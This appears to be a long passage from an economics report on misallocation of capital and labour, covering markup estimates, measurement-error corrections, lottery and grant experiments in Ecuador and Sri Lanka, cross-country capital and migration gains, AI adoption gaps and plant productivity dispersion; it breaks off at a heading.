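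The 15 percent estimate could be too high or too low. It is based on public companies, which may not represent the whole economy. No data show which American company buys from which, so Baqaee and Farhi inferred the links from industry totals. They left out all other wedges, which could add to the damage from markups or offset it. They also held technology fixed, although the prospect of a markup is part of why companies invent things. According to Klenow's lecture slides, *Misallocation* (2023), Chris Edmond, Virgiliu Midrigan and Daniel Xu estimate a smaller loss, equivalent to about 7 percent of consumption. Only a third of that comes from differences between markups, and most of the rest comes from their average level. Baqaee and Farhi attribute the difference between the two estimates mainly to Edmond and his co-authors counting only the markup differences that go with a company's size.

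#### Getting richer while falling further behind

Baqaee and Farhi also found that reallocation towards high-markup companies accounted for about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2015. A company with a high markup sells too little, so moving workers there from a company that sells at cost raises the value of output. Average markups rose mainly because high-markup companies grew, and less because individual companies raised their prices.

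Suppose an economy has 100 workers and two firms, with an elasticity of substitution of 3 between their products. The first firm sells at cost. The second charges 50 percent over cost, is three quarters as productive and employs 14 of the workers. The second firm's productivity then rises by a third, to match the first's. If no workers moved, the economy's output would rise by 6.4 percent. But the second firm's price falls, and it wins customers and grows to 23 workers. This adds another 5.1 percent to output, so reallocation provides nearly half of the growth.

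The economy's maximum possible output also rises, by 13.1 percent, while actual output rises by 11.8 percent. The economy goes from 4.2 percent to 5.3 percent below its frontier because the distorted firm now makes up more of it. Baqaee and Farhi found that the United States also moved further from its frontier after 1997, even as reallocation helped it grow.

### Errors in the accounts

Suppose the small shoe factory really earned $2 million, and its books include another $1.175 million by mistake. Its true revenue per worker is then $100,000, the same as at the large factory, so moving workers would gain nothing, and the 7.1 percent came entirely from the bookkeeping mistake.

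Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020) showed in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* how to detect such mistakes by following plants over time. If the small factory doubles its workforce and its true revenue, its recorded revenue rises only 63 percent, from $3.175 million to $5.175 million, because the overstated $1.175 million stays the same. Plants with overstated revenue should therefore see their recorded revenue grow more slowly than their inputs.

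One study sorted plants into ten groups by revenue productivity and measured how revenue growth varied with input growth in each. Without measurement error, revenue should grow roughly one for one with inputs in every group. In the United States, a 1 percent rise in inputs went with a 1.05 percent rise in revenue in the lowest group but only 0.54 percent in the highest. In India the figures were 1.09 and 0.88. The study used this pattern to estimate how much of the measured difference in revenue productivity between plants was real.

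Before the correction, the average gain from full equalisation was 111 percent in India and 123 percent in the United States. These gains were so large partly because the calculation used an elasticity of 4 and counted materials as an input. The correction lowered the gain by about 20 percent in India, to 89 percent, and by about 60 percent in the United States, to 49 percent. The raw data also implied that American manufacturing produced three fifths of what it could in 1978 and only one third in 2013, a decline that would have cut TFP growth by 1.7 percentage points a year. The correction removed two thirds of that decline.

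Even the corrected American figure is probably too high. The method cannot detect errors that grow in proportion to a plant's size, such as always overstating revenue by 10 percent. Bils and colleagues also tested it on simulated plants whose true wedges they knew. When they matched the simulation to American data for 2006–13, the method attributed about a quarter of the variation to real wedges, but the true share was about one fiftieth.

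Some errors make misallocation look smaller than it is. The Census Bureau fills gaps in American survey returns with estimates, and Klenow reports that Martin Rotemberg and Kirk White think this makes American plants look more alike than they are. If so, the United States is a less efficient benchmark than Hsieh and Klenow assumed, and the gap in misallocation between it and India is smaller. According to *Allocating Misallocation* (2026), a working paper on the Census Bureau's website, measured misallocation has risen in most of American manufacturing, but a few industries account for over half of the fall in efficiency. Researchers could study those industries first to see whether the factories have changed or only their survey returns.

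### Experiments on real firms

Even with corrected accounts, the estimates depend on the assumption that all plants in an industry use the same formula to turn inputs into output. A surveyor who works alone may earn twice what the business costs to run, yet gain almost nothing from hiring an assistant. Economists who assume that doubling the inputs doubles the output ("constant returns to scale") will take that profit as a sign that the business should be bigger.

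The direct way to measure a firm's marginal product is to change its inputs at random and see how much its output changes. *Misallocation in Firm Production* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2026) uses a system in Ecuador that came close to doing this. From 2009, the government awarded small public construction contracts by lottery among qualified firms. The study covers 18,474 lotteries and 9,393 firms, and links the lottery results to tax records. The median contract was worth $32,000 and lasted about two months.

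For every $1,000 that a firm won beyond what it could expect from its entries, its sales rose by $669 and its costs by $583 over that year and the next. An extra dollar of inputs therefore brought in about $1.15, so the average wedge was above zero. But misallocation depends mostly on how much the return differs between firms. Carrillo and colleagues found very similar responses among firms that differed in size and other characteristics. They then used a statistical method that also allows for unobserved differences between firms, and estimated a sales-weighted average return of $1.126 per dollar, with a variance of 0.014.

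With an elasticity of 3, the triangle formula gives a loss of ½ × 3 × 0.014, or 2.1 percent of output, for that variance. They assumed that leisure makes up half of what households value, so the loss is 1.0 percent of that total value. The industry as a whole is also too small, since the average return is above a dollar, and this adds 0.6 percent, for a combined loss of 1.6 percent.

With constant returns to scale assumed instead, the variance for the same firms was 0.850 and the loss was 66 percent. The firms seem to differ in how well they can scale up, and the usual assumption of constant returns makes those differences look like misallocation.

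The contrast between the 66 and 1.6 percent estimates is uncertain. The 66 percent comes from an approximation that is accurate only for small wedges, and these are very large. A version that uses logarithms gives a loss of 6.9 percent under the same assumption, so the usual method's estimate may be four times too high rather than forty. The 1.6 percent is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval extends to 26.1 percent, although 80 percent of the estimates from resampled data were below 7 percent. The method also assumes that each firm has the same wedge on all its inputs. The government is a major customer in this industry, so Carrillo and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that an unregulated market would do as well.

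#### Cash grants in Sri Lanka

*Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2008) used a similar approach in Sri Lanka and found a much larger loss. The study gave randomly assigned grants to very small businesses, and the extra capital earned 4.6 to 5.3 percent a month, far above market interest rates. Returns depended on the owner's ability and household wealth, and businesses owned by women had no positive return.

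David Hughes and Jeremy Majerovitz later used these grants to measure how much returns vary between businesses, as Majerovitz describes in *Using RCTs to Answer Macroeconomic Questions*. They predicted each business's return from data recorded before the grants, including its capital, labour and profits and its owner's schooling. The average return was 8 percent a month with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points, so some businesses were losing money on their capital while others could have earned far more with additional capital. Moving capital to where it would earn the most would raise these businesses' total output by 22 percent. Hsieh and Klenow's method gives 34 percent for the same businesses.

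The 22 percent covers only capital, and only the differences in returns that those facts could predict. Majerovitz sees ignoring unpredictable differences as an advantage, because an investment that was a good bet but failed isn't misallocated. The estimated variance of returns is still a lower bound, since owners and lenders may know things about a business that the survey didn't record.

The usual method overestimated the loss in both countries, by about half in Sri Lanka and by a factor of at least four in Ecuador. The remaining loss is large in Sri Lanka and small in Ecuador. One plausible reason is that the Ecuadorian firms could expand or shrink within months, whereas a poor shopkeeper without savings may go years without the money for a fridge.

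### Differences that an ideal planner would keep

Differences between marginal products are not necessarily waste, even when they are measured perfectly. *Wedges* (Bergquist, Lashkari and Verhoogen, 2026) compares the market with the choices of a social planner, an imaginary ruler who wants the best outcome for everyone but has the same technology. A difference, or wedge, is distortionary if the planner would remove it and technological if the planner would keep it. Bribes, monopoly power and taxes that favour some firms create distortionary wedges.

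Many technological wedges arise because firms invest for the future. A restaurant in a new town may need two years to build up regular customers, and its revenue per worker is low in the meantime. Moving its staff to a busier restaurant would raise output this year but lower it later. A planner would consider the value of workers' output over time, so returns in any single year would differ across firms even in the best possible economy.

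Economists disagree about how much adjustment costs matter in practice. John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker studied 40 countries and found that capital adjustment costs could explain 80 to 90 percent of the variation between industries and countries in the spread of returns to capital, according to the review article *Misallocating Misallocation?* (Ghatak and Mookherjee, 2025). Klenow doubts this because most differences between plants last for years, while adjustment costs should produce gaps that close as firms catch up, and because the survey behind the study has a lot of missing data. His objection makes adjustment costs a less likely explanation, but lasting gaps could also come from permanent differences in technology, and a planner maximizing output would keep those gaps too.

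Klenow counts resources as misallocated only if a government could make someone better off and nobody worse off using taxes and subsidies that pay for themselves, and only if it can observe what it taxes. Physically unavoidable transport costs are therefore not misallocation. A lender's ignorance of which borrowers are reliable may not count either, if the government would be just as ignorant.

Researchers can also study one wedge at a time instead of inferring all of them at once. Bergquist and colleagues prefer this approach because it makes clearer what the evidence rests on and what a government might do about the wedge. The losses traced to single causes have tended to be modest compared with the estimated totals. For example, Ghatak and Mookherjee cite an estimate that reducing court delays throughout India to the level of its least congested state would raise manufacturing productivity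 by 4 percent. Many such causes might add up to a large loss, or the totals might be too high. Studies of single wedges can't settle this, as Bergquist and colleagues acknowledge, because each covers a particular place that may not represent the whole economy.

### Why fixing one distortion can make things worse

Suppose two identical shoe companies both charge 20 percent over cost. Buyers and workers divide evenly between them, which is the efficient split. If a competition authority then forces one company to sell at cost, customers switch to it, and with an elasticity of substitution of 3 it ends up with 63 percent of the workers. The total number of workers is unchanged, but the value of the shoes falls by 1.2 percent. Removing one markup creates misallocation because the two equal markups had kept the companies' relative prices in line with their relative costs.

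Economists call this the problem of the second best. Because of it, the gain from equalising all marginal products at once is a poor guide to the gain from any single reform. A government also needs to know why marginal products differ, since the same pattern can call for opposite policies. Ghatak and Mookherjee compare two models that both fit the facts about firms in poor countries. In one, taxes and regulations fall more heavily on productive firms and hold them back, so taxing larger firms more heavily always does harm. In the other, poor entrepreneurs cannot borrow enough to reach an efficient size, and taxing larger firms more heavily can make people better off in a wide range of circumstances.

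Two episodes from their review show that foreign capital can either reduce misallocation or worsen it. When India gave more industries access to foreign capital, the misallocation of capital and labour in those industries fell, especially where local banks were weak. In Spain, falling interest rates between 1999 and 2012 brought in foreign capital, which went disproportionately to less productive firms that could already borrow easily. Returns to capital became more unequal and productivity fell.

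Some dispersion in marginal products can be useful. Bergquist and colleagues mention work by Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent on companies that own several plants. A company that can't borrow enough to modernise two plants may do better to modernise one properly and leave the other until later. The plants' marginal products will then differ, but output will be higher than if the company had split the money evenly.

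### A defensible range

| Study | Firms | Usual method | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and Klenow | US manufacturing, 1997 | 43% | 26% |
| Bils and colleagues | US manufacturing, 1978–2013 | 123% | 49% |
| Bils and colleagues | Indian manufacturing, 1985–2013 | 111% | 89% |
| Majerovitz | Sri Lankan microenterprises, capital only | 34% | 22% |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Ecuadorian construction | 66% (6.9% in logs) | 1.6% |

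Every correction in the table lowers the estimate. The 26 percent for the United States comes from Hsieh and Klenow's own check, which used each plant's earlier figures to filter out short-lived errors. The two American corrections are hard to compare because they start from different assumptions, but they can be roughly combined. In Hsieh and Klenow's formula, the logarithm of the gain is proportional to the variance of log revenue productivity, and Bils and colleagues regard about 38 percent of that variance as real for 1992–98. Applying that share to the 43 percent gain for 1997 reduces it to about 15 percent. In their simulation of the same period, the true share was only 18 percent, which would reduce the gain to about 7 percent.

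These figures are close to the estimates based on markups, but partly by coincidence, because markups are only one kind of wedge and public companies are a different sample. A reasonable range for the potential gain in American manufacturing is 5 to 20 percent. Achieving all of it over ten years would add 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points a year to the sector's growth, but some of the gain probably comes from technological wedges that nobody should remove.

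For poor countries, a gain of 20 to 60 percent from reallocating resources is easier to defend than the 100 percent or more in the raw figures. The lower end is close to the Sri Lankan result, and the upper end is Hsieh and Klenow's gain from reaching American efficiency. The potential gain may be larger in farming. Klenow cites an estimate that reallocating land could more than triple farm productivity in Malawi. But he also cites Douglas Gollin and Christopher Udry, who studied farms in Uganda and Tanzania and attributed two thirds of the apparent dispersion in productivity to shocks, measurement error and differences between plots.

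The Ecuadorian result is the main reason to think that even these ranges may be too high, but no one has run a similar test on American factories. The construction firms had a median of two employees and took on jobs that lasted a couple of months, so they could adjust their inputs much faster than factories whose machines last for decades. Misallocation is probably smaller in such an industry than in most others. But the finding that firms differ in their returns to scale probably applies widely, and it would lower the estimates for any industry in which economists have assumed the same returns to scale for every firm.

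Most of the evidence also comes from manufacturing, which is a small part of a rich economy. Klenow counts 37 studies of misallocation in 24 countries, but says that too few cover services, shops and farms. These estimates miss barriers that affect every firm equally. If no company hires women as engineers, this doesn't create differences in revenue productivity between companies, so no loss shows up in the estimate. Yet Klenow reports that between 1960 and 2018 the share of white women in high-skilled occupations such as law, medicine and engineering rose from 5 to 21 percent, and the share of Black men from 2.5 to 15.5 percent. He and his co-authors estimate that better use of talent may have accounted for 40 percent of the growth in American GDP per person between 1960 and 2010.

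## Capital and labour across borders

The gaps between countries are far wider than those between firms in the same country. Some economies have about a hundred times as much capital per worker as others, and similar workers can earn ten times as much in one country as in another. Even so, most estimates of the gain from moving capital to poor countries are a few percent of world output or less. Estimates of the gain from moving workers to rich countries are much larger and much less certain.

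### What capital earns in Bolivia and France

A country with few machines does not necessarily need more of them. It may also lack engineers, reliable electricity or good roads, so that another machine would add little. Lucas raised this possibility in 1990, when he asked why so little capital flows from rich countries to poor ones. Caselli and Feyrer (2006), in *The Marginal Product of Capital*, tested it with the national accounts of 53 countries for 1996. If markets are competitive, capital earns its marginal product, so

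marginal product of capital = capital's share of income × output ÷ capital stock

In Bolivia, output per worker was $6,705, capital per worker was $7,091, and 33 percent of income went to something other than labour. Multiplying that share by the ratio of output to capital gives a return on capital of 31 percent a year. The same calculation gives 9 percent for France. The return averaged 27.2 percent in the poorer countries and 11.4 percent in the richer ones, which suggests that too much of the world's capital is in richer countries.

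But much of the income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of land, forests and mines, which can't be moved abroad. Caselli and Feyrer used World Bank estimates of each country's wealth to separate this income from the income of machines and buildings, assuming that all wealth earns the same return. In Bolivia, machines and buildings were only about a quarter of wealth, so the correction lowers their estimated share of income from 33 to 8 percent and their estimated return from 31 to 8 percent. It lowers the French return only from 9 to 6 percent.

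The second correction is for prices. Relative to other goods, machines and buildings cost twice as much in Bolivia as in France, so a Bolivian investor gives up more of those goods to get the same machine. Allowing for this lowers the Bolivian return to 5 percent and raises the French one to 8 percent. With both corrections, the average return is 6.9 percent in the poorer countries and 8.4 percent in the richer ones.

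Caselli and Feyrer then calculated how much world output would rise if existing capital moved until its return was the same everywhere. The gain is 2.9 percent without the corrections and 0.1 percent with both.

The price correction takes the high price of machines as given. If machines are expensive because a government taxes them, the government could remove the extra cost. Caselli and Feyrer take no position on why machines are expensive. Correcting only for land and natural resources gives a gain of 0.6 percent, which is still small.

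### Why later estimates differ

Monge-Naranjo, Sanchez and Santaeulalia-Llopis (2016), in *Natural Resources and Global Misallocation*, object to Caselli and Feyrer's correction for land. They estimate the yearly rents from crops, pasture, timber, minerals and fuels, rather than inferring income from natural resources from a country's wealth. These rents are smaller than the wealth figures imply, especially in poor countries, which leaves more income for machines and buildings and so raises their estimated return. For 1995, they put the gain from equalising returns at 2.5 percent of world output without the price correction and 1.8 percent with it.

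They consider this loss large, since 2 percent of world output is roughly what all of Africa produces. They find that it has shrunk since the 1970s, as governments dropped trade restrictions and price controls. Most of the improvement came from countries building up their own capital, with little help from foreign investment.

*International Capital Allocations and the Lucas Paradox Redux* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2019) applied three earlier methods to newer data for 88 countries and got three different answers. Returns were 36 to 45 percent higher in poor countries than in rich ones with Lucas's method, 35 to 49 percent lower with Caselli and Feyrer's, and about the same with the method of Monge-Naranjo and colleagues.

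Chirinko and Mallick then added an estimate of unrecorded production, which is about twice as large a share of the economy in poor countries as in rich ones, and separated private capital from government capital. They also estimated each country's long-run return, because a fast-growing country can have temporarily high returns without any barrier to investment. Long-run returns were 48 percent higher in poor countries than in rich ones for 1970–90 and 77 percent higher for 1991–2014.

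Even so, they estimate that moving the 14 to 21 percent of the world's capital that was in the wrong country would have added only 1.0 to 1.5 percent to world output. As on the two farms, each unit of capital moved adds less than the one before, and the last adds almost nothing.

*Novas Estimativas do Produto Marginal do Capital, 1970-2017* (Mello, 2025), a Brazilian study of 94 countries, corrects its estimates of the return on capital for prices but not for land. The average return in 2017 was about 19 percent in developing countries and 13 percent in developed ones. Yet the possible gain in world output from reallocating capital across countries was only 0.3 percent, down from 2 percent in the 1970s. One likely reason the gain was so small is that the averages count every country equally, while China, by far the largest developing economy, had a return of about 13 percent.

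| Study | Countries | Return in poor countries against rich ones | Gain in world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Feyrer | 53, in 1996 | 6.9% against 8.4% | 0.1% |
| Monge-Naranjo and colleagues | 76, in 1995 | Higher in most poor regions | 1.8% |
| Chirinko and Mallick | 88, 1970–2014 | 48–77% higher | 1.0–1.5% |
| Mello | 94, in 2017 | 19% against 13% | 0.3% |

All four calculations keep the world's total capital fixed, so they leave out any extra saving that better returns would encourage. They also do little to explain why returns differ. *Barriers to Global Capital Allocation* (Pellegrino, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2024) models how investors in nearly 100 countries choose where to put their money, given taxes, the risk of expropriation, and differences in geography, language and culture. It estimates that these barriers make world output 6.8 percent lower than it would otherwise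 be. This figure is several times larger than the others, but its accuracy depends on how well the model describes investors.

Removing only some barriers can do harm, which is another case of the problem of the second best. Capelle and Pellegrino (2025), in *Unbalanced Financial Globalization*, found that rich countries had opened more to money coming in and poor countries more to money going out. In their simulations, this uneven opening lowered world output by 5.9 percent, whereas an even one would have raised it.

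### What the world would gain if workers could move

*Economics and Emigration* (Clemens 2011) surveys estimates of how much world output would rise if countries removed all policy barriers to trade in goods, capital flows or migration. The estimates range from 0.3 to 4.1 percent for goods and from 0.1 to 1.7 percent for capital. The four estimates for migration are 67, 96.5, 122 and 147.3 percent.

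The gaps between countries are much larger for wages than for goods or financial assets. Shipping a good abroad costs on average about as much as a 74 percent tariff, and the price of the same financial asset rarely differs by more than 15 percent between countries. Clemens and two co-authors compared the real earnings of 35-year-old urban men with nine to twelve years of schooling who were born and educated in the same country, some of whom had moved to the United States. For countries such as Haiti, Nigeria and Egypt, those who had moved earned over 1,000 percent more.

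Economists estimate the output gain from migration by giving each region a production function in which extra workers lower the wage. They fit these functions to today's wages and populations, then calculate how much output would rise if workers moved until wages were equal. Clemens gives a rough version. Suppose a billion people earn $30,000 a year in a rich region and six billion earn $5,000 in a poor one. The first migrants gain 60 percent of the difference, or $15,000, because migrants may be less productive than existing workers. The gain shrinks as more people move, so the average is $7,500. If three billion people move, they gain about $23 trillion, or 38 percent of world output.

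The two-farm formula gives a similar answer. If migrants are as productive as everyone else, free movement raises world output by 43 percent. But wages become equal only after five of the six billion people have left the poor region, and by then wages in the rich region have fallen by 59 percent. They would fall less if capital moved with the workers. In Klein and Ventura's study, one of those Clemens surveys, most of the gain depends on capital moving too.

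### How far to trust the migration estimates

#### Are migrants different from people who stay?

People who emigrate may be unusually able or determined, in which case the wage gap exaggerates what others would gain. Visa lotteries are a good test of this because chance decides who goes. Clemens cites a study of Tongans who applied to move to New Zealand, which found that lottery winners gained only somewhat less than the simple wage gap suggested. His own study of a visa lottery for Indian software workers found that selection could not explain most of their gains. For the United States, plausible amounts of selection explain no more than half of the wage gap.

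But lottery applicants are still people who wanted to move, and the billions who would have to move in the largest estimates might do less well. The estimated gains are very sensitive to how productive migrants are. Moses and Letnes found a gain of 96.5 percent when they assumed that migrants are as productive as the host country's workers, but only 9.6 percent when they assumed that migrants are a fifth as productive. Clemens considers the lower assumption extremely conservative, and the lottery evidence supports him.

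#### Would migrants change the place they move to?

If the same Haitian worker earns far more in Miami than in Port-au-Prince, most of the difference must come from the place. Clemens notes that research on national output also attributes most of the gap between rich and poor countries to productivity that workers do not take with them when they move. But a place may be productive partly because of its laws, habits and trust between strangers, which a very large inflow of migrants could weaken.

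Clemens found no documented case in which immigration caused a large fall in output. A century after economists worried about this, the American population had quadrupled and the United States was still the world's leading economy. When apartheid ended in South Africa, a poor population that outnumbered the rich one by six to one gained the right to live and work anywhere in the country, and white workers' wages did not fall substantially. These cases are encouraging, but none involved anything like half of the world's poor moving to countries with different governments.

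Clemens and Lant Pritchett later modelled this risk in *The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions* (2016). In their model, migrants bring some of their home country's low productivity with them and lose it as they assimilate, but assimilation may slow as their numbers grow. On the evidence available, they concluded that the most efficient policy would admit more people than rich countries do now but stop short of open borders.

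The departure of skilled people could also harm the countries they leave. Clemens points out that the African countries that lost the most doctors and nurses have better health than the others. This suggests that the harm is small compared with other influences on health, though it doesn't prove that emigration is harmless, since better-off countries may train more doctors.

#### How many people would go?

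The largest estimates require between half and nearly all of the poor region's people to leave. In Gallup's surveys, a little over 40 percent of adults in the poorest quarter of countries said they would like to move permanently if they could, though it is much easier to say this than to move. Still, demand far exceeds the places available. The American visa lottery for 2010 drew 13.6 million applications for 50,000 visas.

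The estimates for smaller movements are more useful. Clemens collected several, including those by Iregui, by Walmsley and Winters, and by van der Mensbrugghe and Roland-Holst.

| Study | Share of the poor region's people who move | Gain in world output |
|---|---|---|
| Walmsley and Winters | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| van der Mensbrugghe and Roland-Holst | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Klein and Ventura | 7.3% | 10% |
| Moses and Letnes | 10.3% | 22% |
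| Iregui | 24% | 31% |

World output rises by between 0.75 and about 2 percent for each 1 percent of the poor region's population that moves. A newer estimate, from *Efficiency Gains from Liberalizing Labor Mobility* (Docquier, Machado and Sekkat, 2015), fits this pattern. The paper uses survey data to estimate that about 400 million people, roughly 7 percent of the population of poorer countries, want to migrate. It estimates that opening borders would raise world output by 11.5 to 12.5 percent, or by 7 to 18 percent under other assumptions.

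Monge-Naranjo and colleagues estimate a gain of 40 to 50 percent if workers move until their marginal products are equal, though with drastic wage cuts in rich countries. They also tried the opposite extreme, in which wage gaps are entirely the extra pay that people demand for living in some places. When they kept every country's real wages at their actual level and let both workers and capital move, the gain was at most 6 percent by the 2000s, and most of the movement was towards middle-income countries.

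A reasonable central estimate of the gain from open borders is therefore around 10 percent of world output. This is far larger than most estimates for capital and far smaller than the 67 to 147 percent Clemens reported.

### Sending the skill instead of the worker

Better calculation would do little to capture this gain, because voters support migration barriers for reasons that include wages, public services and national identity. In a 2010 poll, 59 percent of people in the United Kingdom said there were too many immigrants. Economists have proposed ways to compensate residents, such as charging each immigrant $50,000 or auctioning work permits, which governments could have adopted without AI.

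AI might do more for capital. If unfamiliar languages and a lack of information keep investors out of some countries, software that translates company accounts and reads local news could bring some of them in. But it would not change taxes or the risk of expropriation.

AI could also do skilled work in places that skilled people cannot or will not move to. A clinic without a doctor could use it to help a nurse make a diagnosis, and a small firm could get legal or engineering advice that nobody nearby can give. The same system can work in thousands of clinics at once, without taking a doctor away from another country as migration does.

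The evidence on migration also suggests a limit to what AI could add. Migrants gain mainly by moving to a more productive place, whereas AI would bring skill to a less productive one. A correct diagnosis is worth much less if the clinic has no medicine, and a good engineering design is worth less if the power often fails.

By Clemens's rough numbers, world output would rise by $6 trillion, or 10 percent, if 400 million people migrated and each gained $15,000. By the same numbers, AI would have to raise the poor region's $30 trillion output by 20 percent to add as much. That is a large increase, but it would reach people who don't want to migrate.

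AI might also reduce the gains from migration for some workers. If it does office work cheaply in rich countries, an Indian programmer has less to gain from moving to California. But a builder or a care worker could have more to gain, because richer customers would want more of the work that AI cannot do.

### Who uses AI so far

AI cannot make up for missing skills where few people use it. The *Anthropic Economic Index* report of September 2025 compared each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population, Canada's 2.9 times, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Across countries, one percent more income per person was associated with about 0.7 percent more use. These figures may exaggerate the gap because they cover only one product, which is popular with programmers.

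Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 percent in the "Global South". Six months earlier the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 percent, so use grew by about 8 percent in both, and the gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a much lower level.

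These figures count users, whether a firm that runs its accounts with AI or a student who asked one question. Cost probably matters more for the heavy use that would raise output than for occasional use. A $20 monthly subscription costs 0.8 percent of a $30,000 annual income but 4.8 percent of a $5,000 one.

If rich countries keep their lead, AI will make the world richer but leave it further below its frontier, defined here as what the world could produce if people were free to move. Suppose AI raises productivity by 50 percent in Clemens's rich region and by 10 percent in the poor one. If nobody moves, world output rises by 30 percent. But the gain from free movement, by the two-farm formula, rises from 43 to 59 percent, because each worker who cannot leave the poor region now misses out on more.

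## The gap between the best producers and the rest

Even if every worker and machine were in the right firm, output could still fall far short of the frontier, because some firms produce much less than others with the same workers and machines. Studies of misallocation mostly leave this loss out. Carrillo and colleagues allow for construction firms in Ecuador that charge the wrong price or hire too many people, but they assume that no firm could get more output from the same inputs. Their estimate of a 1.6 percent loss therefore excludes any loss from firms building inefficiently. Hsieh and Klenow also take each plant's productivity as given and consider only how inputs should be divided among plants.

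### Measuring the distance to best practice

Two producers are easy to compare when they use a single input, but most use several, in different proportions. Farrell's index of efficiency therefore compares each producer with a mix of the best ones.

Suppose three bakeries each bake 1,000 loaves a day. Bakery A does it with 4 workers and 2 ovens, Bakery B with 2 workers and 4 ovens, and Bakery C with 5 workers and 5 ovens. Baking half the loaves A's way and half B's way would take 3 workers and 3 ovens. Bakery C's technical efficiency is 3/5, or 60 percent, because it could bake as much with 40 percent fewer workers and ovens. A and B are both 100 percent efficient.

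Farrell kept this separate from the cost of choosing the wrong mix of inputs. If a worker costs $100 a day and an oven $50, C spends $750. Cutting both inputs by 40 percent would bring that down to $450, but B's method costs only $400. C's overall efficiency is 53 percent (400/750), which is its technical efficiency of 60 percent multiplied by its efficiency in choosing the mix, 89 percent (400/450).

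The index compares bakeries only with other bakeries in the data, so if all three waste flour in the same way, none of them scores lower for it. Missing records can also make a bakery look worse than it is. Suppose A and B each rely on an unpaid relative who is missing from the records. Then A really uses 5 workers and 2 ovens, and B uses 3 workers and 4 ovens. The best even mix becomes 3.5 of each, and C's true score is 70 percent.

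### Twice the output from the same inputs

Economists usually measure the productivity gap within an industry by comparing the plant at the 90th percentile with the plant at the 10th. Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity* (2010) reports an average ratio of 1.92 within narrow American manufacturing industries, so the better plant makes almost twice as much with the same measured inputs. The ratio is about 2.3 in an industry whose gap is one standard deviation above the average. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish industries.

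The gaps are wider when productivity is measured per unit of a single input. De Lyon and Dechezleprêtre (2025), in *The great dispersion in energy productivity between firms*, compared firms in nine countries and found that the firm at the 90th percentile produced five times as much per worker as the one at the 10th, and 20 times as much per unit of energy.

If the productivity of American plants is distributed symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, the median plant would produce 39 percent more if it were as productive as the plant at the 90th percentile. The gain for a whole industry would be smaller, because the more productive plants already make more than their share of the output. Part of the 39 percent is not inefficiency. Syverson calls total factor productivity (TFP) in some ways "a measure of our ignorance", and a plant with better-trained staff or a stronger brand will look more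 efficient than a rival with identical methods.

Prices also distort these gaps, because a plant that charges more for the same goods looks more productive. Hsieh and Klenow treated similar gaps in revenue productivity as evidence of misallocation, so adding the 39 percent to their estimated gains would count some gaps twice. But productivity gaps are larger when measured in physical output than in revenue, because more efficient plants tend to charge less.

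Some of the gap is also temporary. Syverson reports that a plant keeps, on average, 60 to 80 percent of its productivity lead or lag from one year to the next, so a plant 20 percent ahead of its industry this year will probably be 12 to 16 percent ahead next year. More productive plants are also more likely to survive in nearly every country and period that economists have studied, but competition hasn't removed the weak ones fast enough to close the gaps.

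### Whether the leaders are pulling away

The OECD's *The best versus the rest* found that the leading firms in 24 rich countries pulled further ahead of the rest between 2001 and 2013, although in theory weaker firms should grow faster because they have more to copy. It defined the leaders as the top 5 percent of firms in each industry and year, across all the countries together. Their output per worker grew by 2.8 percent a year in manufacturing, against 0.6 percent for all other firms. In services the figures were 3.6 and 0.4 percent. Over twelve years, those rates widen the gap by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 46 percent in services. An OECD update to 2020 still shows the gap widening.

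In manufacturing, all of the widening came from TFP, not from the leaders buying more machines. In services, the leaders' market power had grown, but higher markups explain less than a third of the widening in TFP. The OECD suspects that good methods are spreading more slowly than they used to, partly because overall TFP did worse in the industries where the gap widened most, which would be odd if the leaders were just inventing faster. The gap also widened most where governments had done least to open markets to competition. The OECD calculates that if retail and professional services had opened up as quickly as telecommunications, their gap might have widened by up to 50% less.

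Berlingieri, Blanchenay and Criscuolo, in *The great divergence(s)*, studied 16 countries and also found that firms have grown further apart, but mainly at the bottom. In their data, the top pulled away only in services, and only after 2005. The OECD sample excludes firms with 20 or fewer employees, so it is a poor guide to the weakest ones. Either way, ordinary firms now have more to gain from copying the best than they did in 2001.

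### Free consultants for Indian weaving mills

An experiment that gives some firms better methods can settle how much of a gap comes from bad methods, which statistics can't do. Starting in 2008, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues ran such an experiment, described in *Does Management Matter*, with 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai that wove cotton cloth in 28 plants. The firms had about 270 employees on average, which put them among the largest 1 percent of Indian manufacturers.

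An international consultancy checked the plants for 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Before the experiment, 93 percent of the plants due to receive help recorded quality defects, but only 29 percent looked at the records daily and none had a standard way of acting on them. The consultants spent a month at every plant in the experiment and gave its managers recommendations. At randomly chosen firms, they stayed four more months to help carry out the recommendations.

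In *Do Management Interventions Last*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) report that the plants that received the extra help raised the share of the 38 practices they used by 38 percentage points. Those that received only the recommendations raised it by 12 points, about a third as much. More than 100 other mills in the area didn't change at all.

Output at the helped firms rose by 9.4 percent and TFP by 16.6 percent compared with the firms that got only the advice. Workers mended less faulty cloth, looms broke down less often and the plants held less stock. The researchers estimated that annual profits rose by $325,000 per plant, which roughly doubled them.

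The owners had missed these profits mostly because of what they knew and believed. *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that owners doubted that simple, common practices such as measuring defects would raise profits, and had often never heard of less common ones such as daily factory meetings. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative. Competitors had not driven the badly run mills out of business because a well-run firm could grow only as far as its directors' time allowed.

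#### Nine years later

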